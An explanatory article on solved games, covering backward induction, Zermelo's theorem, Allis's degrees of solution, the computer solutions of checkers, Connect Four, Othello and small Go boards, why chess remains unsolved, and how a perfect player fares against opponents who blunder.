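# Solved games and perfect play against fallible opponents

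## What does it mean to solve a game?

A game is solved when people know how it will end if neither side makes a mistake. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), for example, two careful players always draw, as most children find out for themselves. Checkers (draughts on an 8 × 8 board) is also a draw, but proving this took an enormous computer search, finished in 2007. Nobody knows what the result of chess would be if both sides played perfectly.

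Solving a game is different from beating people at it. A solution gives the result against an opponent who plays perfectly. Real opponents usually make mistakes, and a player may gain a good deal from knowing where those mistakes are likely. Explaining how far the two differ requires exact terms, most of which come from game theory.

### Trees, strategies and values

The games in this section have two players who move in turn. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (Apt and Simon, 2022) describes such a game as a tree. The root is the starting position, each branch a legal move, and each leaf a finished game with a payoff for each player. Every position that is not a leaf belongs to the player whose turn it is. The game is zero-sum if the two payoffs add up to zero at every leaf. Apt and Simon call it chess-like if the only payoffs are 1 for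 a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Perfect information means that players know every earlier move when they choose their next one.

A strategy here is a function that picks one move at every position where it is the player's turn, including positions that the player's own earlier moves rule out. Once both players have fixed their strategies, the game follows a single path from the root of the game tree to a leaf.

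Each position also has a game-theoretic value, which is the result (win, draw or loss) when both sides play perfectly from there on. Perfect play is itself defined by these values, but working backward from the end of the game avoids the circularity. At a leaf, the rules fix the value. One step earlier, the player to move picks the best of the positions within reach. If all values are counted from the first player's side, a position is worth the maximum of its successors' values when the first player moves, and the minimum when the second player does. Repeating this step up to the root is called backward induction.

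A small game shows the whole procedure. Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of ten, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

When no counters are left, the player to move has lost, because the opponent took the last one. With one, two or three left, the player to move takes them all and wins. With four left, every move leaves one, two or three, so the opponent can win. With five, six or seven left, the player to move can win by leaving four. With eight left, every move leaves five, six or seven, so the opponent can win. With nine or ten left, the player to move can win by leaving eight.

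| Counters left | Result for the player to move | Moves that win |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lost | None (the game is over) |
| 1 | Won | Take 1 |
| 2 | Won | Take 2 |
| 3 | Won | Take 3 |
| 4 | Lost | None |
| 5 | Won | Take 1 |
| 6 | Won | Take 2 |
| 7 | Won | Take 3 |
| 8 | Lost | None |
| 9 | Won | Take 1 |
| 10 | Won | Take 2 |

So the first player wins by taking two counters and then always leaving a multiple of four. There are 274 different ways to play this game, but the table needs only eleven rows because the value depends only on the size of the pile, not on earlier moves. Evaluating each position just once also makes it possible to solve some larger games in which searching every line of play would be impossible in practice.

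### What Zermelo proved

The general result behind this procedure is named after Ernst Zermelo, a German mathematician better known for his work on set theory. Its usual modern form concerns chess: either White can force a win, or Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw. Textbooks often credit Zermelo with proving this in 1913 by backward induction. Schwalbe and Walker translated the German paper in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* (1997) and concluded that most modern versions of his result are to some degree wrong.

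Zermelo wanted to know whether one could define the value of a position mathematically, without psychological notions such as a "perfect player". He worked with sets of possible continuations. White is in a winning position if there is a non-empty set of continuations that meets two conditions. Every continuation in the set ends in a win for White within some fixed number of moves, and wherever Black could have moved differently, the set also includes a continuation that branches off with that move. If no such set exists, Zermelo looked for a second kind of set, on which White can put off defeat forever. If that doesn't exist either, Black can force a win. He used no stopping rule, so a game could go on forever, and he counted an endless game as a draw.

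According to Schwalbe and Walker, this three-way division was of minor interest to Zermelo, who cared more about how long a forced win can take. He claimed that it never takes more moves than the game has positions. A longer win would have to repeat a position, he argued, and White could have won sooner by playing the first time as he did the second. In 1927 the Hungarian mathematician Dénes König found a gap in this argument: Zermelo had assumed that Black would reply the same way both times. László Kalmár closed the gap a year or so later. He showed that a player who can win at all can win without repeating a position, even in games with infinitely many positions, and his summary contains the clean division into won, lost and drawn positions that is now named after Zermelo. Schwalbe and Walker trace the first use of backward induction in a proof to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's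 1944 book.

Zermelo did not settle the value of the opening position in chess, and remarked that if anyone did, "chess would of course lose the character of a game at all". One version of his result wrongly says he showed that the player who moves first cannot lose.

*On Zermelo's theorem* (Amir and Evstigneev, 2016) gives a short proof of the theorem that does not use backward induction. The claim that White can force a win means that there is a first move for White such that, for every reply by Black, there is a second move for White such that, for every reply, and so on to the last move, White wins. Negating the claim swaps "there is" and "for every", so that for every first move by White there is a reply by Black such that, and so on, White does not win. One of the two statements must be true, so either White can force a win or Black can force at least a draw. By the same argument with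 the colours swapped, either Black can force a win or White can force at least a draw. Together, these results leave only three cases, in which White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw.

This proof assumes that the game has a maximum length. For chess, Amir and Evstigneev derive one from the repetition rule, which they treat as an automatic draw when the same position occurs a third time with the same player to move. Since the number of positions is finite, every game must end within some very large number of moves. The assumption is stronger than the theorem requires. *Well-Founded Extensive Games with Perfect Information* (2021) extends the result to games with infinite trees, provided that every play ends.

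The other two assumptions are that the game involves no chance and no hidden information. In *Solving games*, Heule and Rothkrantz exclude games with dice, hidden information or negotiation because they say nobody can compute a game-theoretic value for them. That claim is too strong for dice games, where backward induction still works if one averages over the possible rolls. However, the result is an expected score, and neither player can force a definite win or draw.

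Hidden information can leave both players without a winning strategy or even a safe fixed choice. In Matching Pennies, an example that Apt and Simon use, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If the second player sees the first coin before choosing, the game is a small, ordinary tree, and the second player always wins by showing the opposite side. If both choose at once, each choice loses to one of the opponent's, so the best either player can do is randomise.

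### Three degrees of solution

Zermelo's theorem guarantees that chess has a value and gives no help in finding it. Even when someone does find the value of a game, that can mean several things. The computer scientist Victor Allis sorted them out in his doctoral thesis, and his terms are still standard. Allis (1994), in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished three degrees:

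- A game is **ultra-weakly solved** if the value of the starting position is known.
- It is **weakly solved** if, in addition, a strategy is known that secures at least that value from the start, for each of the two players.
- It is **strongly solved** if such a strategy is known for every legal position.

For the second and third degrees, Allis also required that the strategy run on reasonable resources, by which he meant something like a good current computer and a few minutes per move. Without that condition, chess would already count as weakly solved, because a program that searches the full tree is easy to write, even though it would never finish running.

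Hex is the standard example of the first degree. Two players, Red and Blue, take turns placing stones on a rhombus of hexagonal cells. Each owns two opposite sides of the board and wins by joining them with a chain of stones. The Danish polymath Piet Hein invented the game in 1942, and the mathematician John Nash reinvented it in 1948. Nash proved that the first player has a winning strategy on a board of any size. *Infinite Hex is a Draw* (Hamkins and Leonessi, 2023) sketches the proof in three steps.

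1. Hex cannot end in a draw. A complete Red chain cuts Blue's two sides off from each other, so at most one player can win. To see that somebody must, fill the board with stones in any way and walk from one corner along the edges between cells, always with red on the left and blue on the right. At each junction the colour of the next cell dictates the turn. The walk can only end at another corner of the board, and the stones along one side of it then form a winning chain.
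2. Hex is finite and hides nothing, so Zermelo's theorem applies. With draws out of the question, one of the two players has a winning strategy.
3. Suppose it were the second player. The first player could then steal it: put a stone anywhere, pretend that it is not there, and answer the opponent's moves as the second player's strategy prescribes, with the colours and the board reversed to match. If the strategy ever calls for the cell that already holds the extra stone, the first player puts a stone on any other free cell and treats that one as the extra. In Hex an additional stone of one's own never does harm. The first player would therefore win as well, and both players cannot win the same game. So the second player has no winning strategy, and the first player has one.

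The strategy-stealing argument doesn't identify a good move. It has the first player place a stone anywhere and then steal the second player's winning strategy, but no such strategy exists, so the argument gives no reason to think that every opening wins. Hamkins and Leonessi illustrate their article with a small game they played against each other, in which Red moved first and lost despite knowing the theorem.

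Strategy-stealing also assumes that an extra move cannot hurt, which is false in many games. With eight counters on the table, the player to move would rather pass. In some chess positions, a player loses only because they have to move, so strategy-stealing cannot settle chess. The absence of draws in step 1 also depends on the board having edges. Hamkins and Leonessi prove that either player can force a draw on an infinite board.

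Finding the winning moves in Hex takes a search that quickly gets hard. *Solution Methods for Two Player Games* (Müller, 2023) reports that researchers have worked out the result of every opening move on boards up to 9 × 9, and have shown that an opening in the centre wins on the 10 × 10 board. *Playing Games with Algorithms* reports a 1981 proof that deciding who wins from a given Hex position is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer with a moderate amount of memory can solve, given unlimited time. *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (2019) adds that finding a winning first move is hard in general for classes of games to which the strategy-stealing argument applies. The proof covers classes that contain Hex, but it does not settle Hex on an ordinary empty board, where a simple rule for the first move could still be found.

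Checkers is an example of the second degree because there is an explicit strategy that never loses from the starting position. *Measuring the Solution Strength of Learning Agents in Adversarial Perfect Information Games* (Ahmad, Sturtevant and Bowling, 2021) points out that a strategy that guarantees a draw does not necessarily win if the opponent makes a mistake and reaches a lost position.

A weak solution only has to secure for each player at least the value of the starting position. In the counter game, that value is a loss for the second player, so any moves will do. A second player with a weak solution could therefore see the opponent take one counter and leave nine without knowing that the game can now be won. Allis recognized this but still chose weak solution as his threshold for calling a game solved, because a program with such a solution never loses a match in which it plays each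 side equally often.

Tic-tac-toe is strongly solved, and so is the game with the counters because the table covers every position that can arise. With a strong solution, a player can exploit any mistake the opponent makes.

### Perfect play, blunders and ratings

Perfect play never worsens the game-theoretic value for the player making the move. A blunder is a move that does worsen it, from a win to a draw or a loss, or from a draw to a loss. The term here covers every such move, however subtle, though chess players use it only for gross errors.

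With ten counters on the table, taking two is perfect and the other two moves are blunders. When there are eight, every move loses, so none is a blunder. Under the definition, all three moves are then equally good, even if a particular opponent would find one of the resulting positions much harder than the others. Speed doesn't matter either, so a chess player who takes longer than necessary in a won position has not blundered as long as the win is still there. Zermelo was stricter, and counted play as "correct" only if it won as fast as possible or, in a lost position, held out for as long as possible.

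A player who blunders can still win if the opponent blunders in return. If the first player takes one counter and leaves nine, the second player can win by taking one, but taking two leaves seven and gives the first player a winning position again. In a game without draws, whoever makes the last blunder loses. Before then, the advantage can switch between the players any number of times, and it often does when both are fallible, meaning that they blunder with some probability that depends on their skill, the time they have and the position.

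Game-theoretic values do not measure how good such players are. The usual measure is the Elo rating, named after Arpad Elo, who devised it for chess. It gives each player a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts the score between them, with a win worth 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If a player's rating exceeds the opponent's by d points, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

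A player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−200/400)), or about 0.76. Over a hundred games, that could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws; the formula does not distinguish between them. It also does not refer to perfect play. Ratings come from results against other players, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would not change any prediction. A high rating is evidence that a player blunders less often or less badly than the rest of the pool, but it does not show how far the best players in the pool are from perfect play.

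## Which games have been solved, and why is chess not among them?

The counter game needed a table of eleven rows. The same kind of table needs about 4.5 trillion entries for Connect Four and would need around 5 × 10^44 for chess. People have solved games by filling such tables, by searching forward from the opening position, or by combining the two, so that the search runs until it reaches positions already in the table. Solving checkers required both methods and took eighteen years. Chess has far more positions than checkers, although the number of positions is a poorer guide to difficulty than one might expect.

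### Filling a table from the end

Retrograde analysis is backward induction for games in which positions can repeat. Müller outlines the general procedure. For a chess ending with only a few pieces left, it runs as follows:

1. List every legal arrangement of the pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. Mark every checkmate as lost for the player to move, and every stalemate as a draw.
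3. Take back one move from each lost position. Every position that this produces is a win for the player to move, because one winning move is enough.
4. Take back one move from each won position. The earlier position is lost only if all of its legal moves lead to positions that the opponent wins. Programs often keep a count of the moves that still offer hope, and mark the position as lost when the count reaches zero.
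5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until a pass finds nothing new. Every position still unmarked is a draw.

The last step works because a player in an unmarked position has no winning move but has at least one that avoids losing. The players may then shuffle their pieces forever, so a program that tried to follow every line to its end would never finish. The backward method avoids this problem because it doesn't follow lines of play.

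A capture or a pawn promotion leads to a different set of pieces, so programmers start with the smallest sets and work up. King and rook against king has at most 64 × 64 × 64 × 2 = 524,288 arrangements, few enough for a computer to handle easily. A tablebase is a table that covers every position with up to a fixed number of pieces. If it also includes the pass in which each position was settled, a player can pick the fastest win, as Zermelo's stricter definition of correct play requires.

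For some games, a table can cover every position. In 2002, John Romein and Henri Bal strongly solved awari, an African game of sowing and capturing stones. They computed all positions with one stone, then all with two, and so on up to 48. According to Müller, they used a parallel computer with 144 processors and found values for 889,063,398,406 positions, including a draw for the starting position. In 2014, Geoffrey Irving solved Pentago, a game of five in a row on a board with rotating quarters. His solution covered about 3 × 10^15 positions and showed that the first player can force a win.

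### Searching forward to meet the table

A weak solution can leave out most positions. A proof that White can at least draw has to include only one good move for each of White's turns, but it must answer every legal move by Black. Suppose that each position offers ten moves and the game lasts ten moves, counting both players' turns. The full tree has 10^10 lines of play, but the proof for White has only 10^5, because it branches only at Black's five turns. A second proof, that Black can also at least draw, is about as large, and together the two show that the game is a draw.

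Alpha–beta search, the standard method, gets close to this saving by abandoning a move as soon as it finds one reply that refutes it. How close it gets depends on how well the program guesses which move to try first. It can skip the alternatives if it starts with the best move, but a bad first choice wastes time on a branch that proves nothing. Solvers therefore order moves using the same rules of thumb as game-playing programs, and a wrong guess lengthens the proof without making it invalid.

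A tablebase shortens the search because the program can stop when a line of play reaches a position in the table and look up its value. The search only has to connect the opening to the table, and it ignores positions that could arise only if both players departed from the proof's recommended moves. Researchers combined search with a tablebase to solve Nine Men's Morris, another draw, in the 1990s.

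### Checkers

Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, began computing in 1989. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA, 2007) reports his estimate that checkers, in which each side starts with twelve pieces, has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions.

The endgame tables came first. They eventually covered all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, about one in 13 million of all checkers positions. IEEE Spectrum's *checkers solved* gives their compressed size as 237 gigabytes, an average of 154 positions per byte.

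Building the endgame tables took most of the years. *Building the Checkers 10-Piece Endgame Databases*, the team's own account by Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues, reports that the tables for up to eight pieces, covering 444 billion positions, were finished in 1993. IEEE Spectrum gives 1996. Schaeffer then stopped because computers lacked the speed and memory to go further. Work resumed in November 2001, and by June 2003 the tables held 13 trillion positions.

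The forward search started from the opening position with a large book of lines that strong human players considered best. A managing program stored the proof tree and chose which positions to settle next. It passed them to two solvers, which ran independently on many computers. One used alpha–beta search, and the other used proof-number search, which works first on the positions it estimates will take the least work to settle. Many positions did not need an exact value. For example, if one of White's moves is already known to draw, it is enough to know that another move does no better.

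Perfect play by both sides in checkers leads to a draw. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) announced this result in July, in *Checkers Is Solved*. The work had ended that April after about 10^14 calculations, with up to 200 desktop computers running at once.

No person can read such a proof. Anticipating sceptics, Schaeffer and colleagues noted that others had independently verified important components, and they put the proof online. However, Müller points out that the solvers did not store the positions they passed through between the proof tree and the endgame tables, so anyone checking that part has to search it again.

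### Connect Four

In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four wins. James Allen solved it in October 1988, and Allis solved it independently about two weeks later. Both found that the first player wins by starting in the centre column, and their agreement is a fair check on the result. Allis relied on rules about which player can claim which squares rather than on brute computation.

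John Tromp followed in 1995 with a database of every position after eight discs. Since a program can search the rest of the game in seconds, the database was in effect a strong solution. A complete table still seemed infeasible until Böck computed one in 47 hours on a single processor core with 128 gigabytes of memory (*Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, 2025).

Böck's program stored whole sets of positions as binary decision diagrams instead of listing positions one by one. Each diagram is a network of yes-or-no questions about the board, and a position belongs to the set if its answers lead to "true". Positions that share part of their description share part of the network, so one diagram can hold billions of them. The program first worked forward to find all positions with one disc, two discs and so on up to 42. It then worked backward from the full board,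 sorting the positions in each of these layers into wins, draws and losses. One pass per layer is enough because discs never leave the board.

The finished table takes up 89.6 gigabytes and stores about 50 positions per byte. Böck's counts of possible positions matched Tromp's on every board size that Tromp had published, and his values agreed with an earlier partial solution by other researchers. A separate search confirmed that the first player can win with their last disc, the 41st. This result has the strongest support of all the non-trivial ones here, and anybody with a large desktop computer can repeat it.

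### Othello

In Othello, players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip the opposing discs they enclose. The game has about 10^28 positions, roughly 20 million times as many as checkers. Hiroki Takizawa, a researcher at the Japanese company Preferred Networks, claimed a weak solution in October 2023. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) reports that the game's value is again a draw.

Othello needs no separate endgame table, because every move fills a square and a good program can search the last 36 moves exactly. Takizawa used Edax, an existing Othello engine. He first listed all 2,958,551 positions that can arise after ten moves, counting mirror images once, and Edax spent ten seconds estimating the score of each. He then selected 2,587 of them so that, if his predictions for all of these were correct, the opening position had to be a draw.

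He then had to prove the predictions. For each of the 2,587 positions, a program worked out which positions with 36 empty squares would matter if the estimates were right, and Edax solved those to the end. Where an estimate was wrong, the program put in the true value and worked out which other positions needed solving. It repeated this until no open positions remained. Edax solved about 1.5 billion positions in total and visited around 1.5 × 10^18 in the process.

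The evidence that Othello has been solved is weaker than the evidence for Connect Four. 山名 (Yamana, 2024) warned in *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか*, a Japanese explanation of the claim, that the work had neither passed peer review nor been replicated at the time of writing. Takizawa released his code and data. He also noted that most of the computers had error-correcting memory, and argued that a stray hardware error would be very unlikely to change the final result.

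Some programmers worried about Takizawa's changes to Edax. In *Othello is solved (weakly)*, a computer chess forum thread (ernest, 2023), one of them asked whether the modified engine might still skip moves that a proof must examine. Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, read the new code and approved it. He explained that the change affects only the order in which the engine examines moves, and that Edax turns off its risky shortcuts when it solves a position to the end. His review covered only the modification, so it does not establish that the whole computation ran correctly. At the speed Takizawa reports, repeating the computation would take one 3 GHz core about 1,300 years, so a full rerun requires a large cluster.

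Takizawa himself describes the result as "just above the criteria for weakly solving". Edax takes a long time on some positions with 36 empty squares, which makes it hard to meet Allis's requirement of a few minutes per move. The program never loses, but it may fail to take advantage of a blunder. Takizawa (2024) addressed this in *Semi-Strongly solved* by defining an intermediate degree of solution, in which one player always plays perfectly and the solution covers every position that the other player can bring about, including through blunders. He achieved this for Othello on a 6 × 6 board. An attempt to list all the positions of the same game ran out of storage after four trillion.

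### New solutions in 2025 and 2026

Apart from Böck's table, the 2025 solutions are for small games. *Collapsi is strongly solved* (2025) covers a two-player game on a grid of playing cards. A program solved all 15,765,750 different deals in 92 minutes, and it finds a perfect move in any position so quickly that a stored table would be little use. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) covers a smaller version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048. The game has one player and new tiles appear at random, so the solution gives the best average result, as with dice games.

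Researchers have made more progress on Go, though nobody is close to solving it on the usual 19 × 19 board. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, October 2026) gives values for 23 small boards that nobody had solved before under the positional superko rule. Eleven of these boards had no known value under any rules.

The rule, positional superko, forbids placing a stone if this would recreate any earlier arrangement of the whole board. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the entire game so far, and the same arrangement of stones can be a win after one history and a loss after another. A program that ignores the history when it looks up a board in its table may get the wrong answer. Kharma and Schintke proved a condition under which stored results can be reused safely. Roughly, a stored proof that one player wins still holds after a different history unless the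 winner would have to recreate a board from that history. If only the loser would repeat a board, the proof still holds because the rule only takes away one of the loser's options. On the 3 × 7 board, reusing proofs in this way cut the search by a factor of about 6,000.

One of the new values differs from an older one. An earlier program found that the first player on a 4 × 7 board captures everything and wins by 28 points, but under superko the margin is only 12. Kharma and Schintke replayed the published line of best play and found that White has a better reply to Black's 25th move. Neither program made a mistake. The older rules allowed a player to lift a ban on recapturing by passing, and superko does not, so a value holds only for the exact rules used to compute it.

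They tested their solver about 78,000 times against slower reference methods and found no discrepancies. They also fed it about 91,000 deliberate errors, only one of which changed a result. Their source code is public, unlike that of earlier solvers for empty Go boards. The work grows about tenfold for every two or three points added to the board. They estimate that solving the 6 × 6 board, which has 36 points, would take at least 50 days on their 192-thread machine, and the standard board has 361 points.

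### How large is chess?

The table compares some solved games. The figures for Qubic (three-dimensional noughts and crosses) and go-moku (five in a row) come from Heule and Rothkrantz.

| Game | Year | Degree | Result | Possible positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qubic | 1980 | Weak | First player wins | 10^30 |
| Connect Four | 1988 | Weak (strong since 1995) | First player wins | 4.5 × 10^12 |
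| Go-moku | 1994 | Weak | First player wins | 10^105 |
| Awari | 2002 | Strong | Draw | 9 × 10^11 |
| Checkers | 2007 | Weak | Draw | 5 × 10^20 |
| Pentago | 2014 | Strong | First player wins | 3 × 10^15 |
| Othello | 2023 (claimed) | Weak | Draw | 10^28 |

The American mathematician Claude Shannon made the best-known estimates for chess in 1950. He assumed about a thousand possibilities for each pair of moves, one by White and one by Black, and a typical game length of 40 pairs, which gives 1,000^40 = 10^120 possible games. He also estimated roughly 10^43 positions by counting the ways to place all 32 pieces. This figure still appears, for instance in Discover's *Computer Scientist Solves The Game of Othello*, but it includes impossible placements and leaves out captures and promotions. Tromp later obtained a better estimate by sampling. He generated a million random arrangements from a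 set of known size, checked what share could arise in a legal game, and multiplied the set's size by that share. This gave about 4.8 × 10^44 legal positions.

As in the counter game, a table needs only one entry per position, so of the two numbers, 10^44 is the relevant one for a strong solution.

Chess tablebases are complete for up to seven pieces, counting the kings. Müller dates the first full seven-piece set to 2012, when programmers computed it on the Lomonosov supercomputer in Moscow. The more compact Syzygy set, which accounts for the rule allowing a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, followed in 2018. It covers about 4.2 × 10^14 positions in roughly 18 terabytes. An additional piece multiplies the number of positions by about a hundred, so all eight-piece endings would need something like two petabytes. Müller listed the eight-piece work as ongoing in November 2023,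 and researchers have computed only parts of the set.

Seven-piece endgame tables cover about one in 10^30 of all chess positions. A complete table would be too large to store. Each entry must record a win, a draw or a loss, and five entries fit into one byte because they have only 3^5 = 243 combinations, as Heule and Rothkrantz note. At that rate, 4.8 × 10^44 positions would take up about 10^44 bytes. If chess positions compressed as well as those in the checkers tables, which hold 154 positions per byte, they would take up 3 × 10^42 bytes. That would still fill about 10^29 hard drives of 30 terabytes each, which together would weigh over ten thousand times as much as the Earth.

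### Could a smaller proof be enough?

Allis solved go-moku, although it has far more positions than chess. According to Heule and Rothkrantz, his solution stores only 138,790 positions, and the solution for Qubic stores 2,929. In both games, the first player can make a series of threats that each leave the opponent only one sensible reply, so the proof hardly branches and most of the possible positions never matter.

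Nobody has found a similar shortcut in the opening position of chess. If chess is a draw, there may be none, since neither side can force a win. A weak solution would then need one proof for each side, like those for checkers and Othello.

If the program always tried the right move first, the search might need to visit about the square root of the number of positions. For chess, this would be around 2 × 10^22, or some 15,000 times as many as Takizawa's program visited, which is conceivable. But the proofs for checkers and Othello took far more steps than this ideal, closer to the two-thirds power of the number of positions. At that rate, chess would need about 6 × 10^29 steps, or 400 billion times the Othello search. Two games are too few for a reliable extrapolation, and chess could turn out easier or harder, but even a large error would leave the task beyond existing computers.

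Chess also lacks some features that helped solve the other two games. An Othello game ends after at most 60 moves. In checkers, captures are compulsory, which limits the choice of moves and tends to reduce the board towards the ten pieces at which the tables begin. Chess players can manoeuvre for hundreds of moves with more than seven pieces on the board, and a solution would have to account for all of those lines.

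A proof that solves chess has to cover even positions where one side is clearly lost. If White gives away a queen for nothing, any chess engine will evaluate the position as winning for Black, and a human analyst would stop there, but a proof has to continue until it reaches a checkmate, a tablebase position or some other certain result. Müller lists this among the obstacles to solving games with neural networks, along with the time each network evaluation takes. The solver also has to consider every move by the losing side, including implausible ones that a player could ignore. In Takizawa's search, a large share of the work went into positions where one player was clearly ahead. Takizawa suggests that chess might be the next major game to be weakly solved, though he thinks it may take theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster machines.

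### Is chess a draw?

Most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play. The better the players, the more often they draw. Correspondence players, who may consult engines and take days over a move, have drawn the great majority of games in recent world championship finals. The organisers of the Top Chess Engine Championship, a long-running tournament for programs, make the engines start from lopsided openings because the best of them nearly always draw from balanced ones.

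In 2020, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind, working with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, had the program AlphaZero play thousands of games of chess against itself. About 88% of the games were drawn at one second per move, and about 98% at one minute per move. If White had a forced win that slightly better play could find, more thinking time should produce more wins for White.

Experts have also tended to be right about comparable games. Othello players expected a draw before Takizawa's computation, and strong checkers players had long drawn most of their games.

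None of this is a proof. Two players who both overlook the same winning idea will draw, however often they play. Modern engines learn from their own games or from those of similar programs, so their mistakes are correlated, and a thousand draws between them are weaker evidence than a thousand independent tests would be. If White's only winning line takes 200 exact moves and looks pointless for the first 150, engines and correspondence players would probably miss it.

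Such surprises have happened on a small scale. For more than a century, chess theorists believed that a king and knight could draw against a king and two bishops by reaching a certain defensive position. In 1983, Ken Thompson's tablebase showed that the bishops generally win, though the win can take 66 moves. Computer solutions of small Go boards have also exposed errors in earlier human analysis, as Müller notes.

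A forced win for Black seems far less likely than one for White, since White scores better at every level of play. But nobody has ruled it out, and the strategy-stealing argument does not work for chess.

### What complexity theory says

Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding whether White can force a win from a given position in chess on an n × n board is EXPTIME-complete. Each side has one king, and the number of other pieces may grow with the board. EXPTIME is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows at most exponentially with the size of the input, and a complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class.

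The proof builds chess positions that work like a logical puzzle. Walls of blocked pieces leave only narrow channels in which other pieces can move, and a player's choice of channel sets a variable to true or false. Whoever can win the puzzle can win the chess position. Since the puzzle is known to require exponential time, so does generalised chess. This result is firmer than the corresponding one for Hex, because there is a proof that EXPTIME-complete problems, such as generalised chess, have no fast solution. Hex is PSPACE-complete, and nearly all computer scientists believe that such problems have no fast solution either, but nobody has proved it.

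The theorem describes how the work grows as the board gets larger, so it does not apply to a board fixed at 8 × 8. That board has a fixed number of positions, and a single table could list the result of perfect play from each one. In complexity theory, looking up a position in that table counts as easy, even if the table is too large to build. John Michael Robson proved in 1984 that checkers on an n × n board is also EXPTIME-complete, but the 8 × 8 game was still solved in 2007.

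The result also concerns positions that Fraenkel and Lichtenstein constructed for the proof, so the normal opening position could still have a simple solution on every board size. The result depends on the rules too, because the proof leaves out the fifty-move rule and so allows games of exponential length. James Storer showed in 1983 that generalised chess is PSPACE-complete instead if the length of a game may grow only polynomially with the board.

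### A game that no program can solve

A sufficiently large computer could in principle solve any of these games, but not the trading card game Magic: The Gathering. Alex Churchill, Stella Biderman and Austin Herrick proved in 2019 that no algorithm can determine the winner in every position of a two-player game of Magic.

They did so by using tournament-legal cards to build a universal Turing machine, an abstract device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape and can carry out any computation. In the card version, a row of creature tokens serves as the tape. Each creature's type stands for a symbol, and its strength indicates its distance from the position being read. Each cycle begins with a spell that weakens all creatures and kills the one at that position. Its death triggers another card, which creates a new creature of the type the machine needs to write. Further effects then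 strengthen or weaken the remaining creatures, depending on their colour, which moves the tape one step. The construction does not depend on hidden hands or shuffled decks, which normally matter a great deal in Magic.

Once the machine is running, the rules force every move. If the simulated program stops, one of the players wins. If it never stops, neither player can break the loop, so under Magic's rules the game is a draw. Predicting the result therefore means predicting whether an arbitrary computer program will stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this.

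Retrograde analysis cannot solve this problem, because it needs a finite list of positions and the number of creatures on a Magic table has no limit. Kalmár's result for games with infinitely many positions still applies, so each position of the card machine is a win, a loss or a draw. A player who must choose between starting the machine and accepting a certain draw also has a correct move, but no program can find it in every case.

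## Does a perfect player beat a fallible one?

Suppose somebody built the full table for chess, with all 4.8 × 10^44 entries, and used it to play a grandmaster. If chess is a draw with perfect play, the player with the table would never lose, but would win only if the grandmaster blundered. The table does not show which moves make a blunder likely.

### What perfect play guarantees

From a won position, a perfect player wins whatever the opponent does. In chess, this player has to make progress if the values of positions take the drawing rules into account. Moving a rook back and forth may keep the position winning for a while, but it eventually becomes a blunder, because repetition or the fifty-move rule would make the game a draw.

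From a drawn position, a perfect player never loses. If the opponent blunders into a lost position, the perfect player wins. Otherwise, the game is a draw.

Perfect play can't guarantee a win or a draw from a lost position. No move there counts as a blunder, not even one that gives away the queen, but the choice can still matter a great deal against a fallible opponent. In the counter game, suppose the opponent always removes one counter, unless three or fewer are left, in which case they take them all. The player to move faces eight counters, a lost position. If the player takes three, five are left, and the opponent's usual move of removing one is the winning reply. If the player takes one or two, seven or six are left, and removing one is a blunder that lets the player win by leaving four.

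In one of the *Artificial Intelligence AIMA Exercises*, students of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook prove that a player who follows backward induction never does worse against a weak opponent than against a perfect one. The proof works back from the end of the game. The player always picks a move that preserves the position's value to them, and no reply by the opponent can lower it, so the result never falls below the value of the starting position. Students must then find a game in which the player would do even better against a weak opponent by playing imperfectly.

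### How blunders add up

In a drawn position, a perfect player needs only one blunder from the opponent and has the rest of the game to wait for it. Suppose the opponent has n moves left to make and blunders on each with probability e, independently of the others. The opponent gets through without a blunder with probability (1 − e)^n, which means a draw, and the perfect player wins all the other games:

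expected score = 1 − ½(1 − e)^n.

Over 40 moves, a blunder rate of 0.1% gives the perfect player an expected score of 0.52. A rate of 1% gives 0.67, and 5% gives 0.94. The formula is only approximate because real blunder rates vary with the position and the time remaining. Still, it shows that small differences in the rate matter a lot over a whole game.

A perfect player also benefits from a long game, because it gives a fallible opponent more chances to blunder. PAllen, in *Is chess fundamentally harder to "effectively" solve than Go?*, a physics forum discussion, imagines an opponent who has the full table but randomly picks a losing move in drawn positions with probability 1/k. PAllen concludes that a perfect player could not improve on simple use of the table, because the errors have no pattern. That isn't quite right, because the length of the game still matters. With k = 100, the opponent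 blunders at least once in 33% of 40-move games and in 63% of 100-move games. A perfect player should therefore avoid lines that end the game early, and also positions in which every legal move draws, since the opponent can't blunder there.

### Why Go is less forgiving than chess

In Go, the player with more points wins. White moves second and receives compensation, called komi, which usually includes half a point to prevent ties. Apart from rare exceptions under some rules, every position is then either won or lost. A perfect player always wins from the winning side, and wins from the losing side if the opponent ever makes a move that gives up the win, because a perfect player never makes such a move.

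PAllen argues that perfect play is therefore far more effective in Go than in chess. The absence of draws alone does not establish this. With the same blunder rate e and the same n moves as before, a perfect player scores 1 from the winning side and 1 − (1 − e)^n from the losing side. The average over both sides is 1 − ½(1 − e)^n, the same as in chess.

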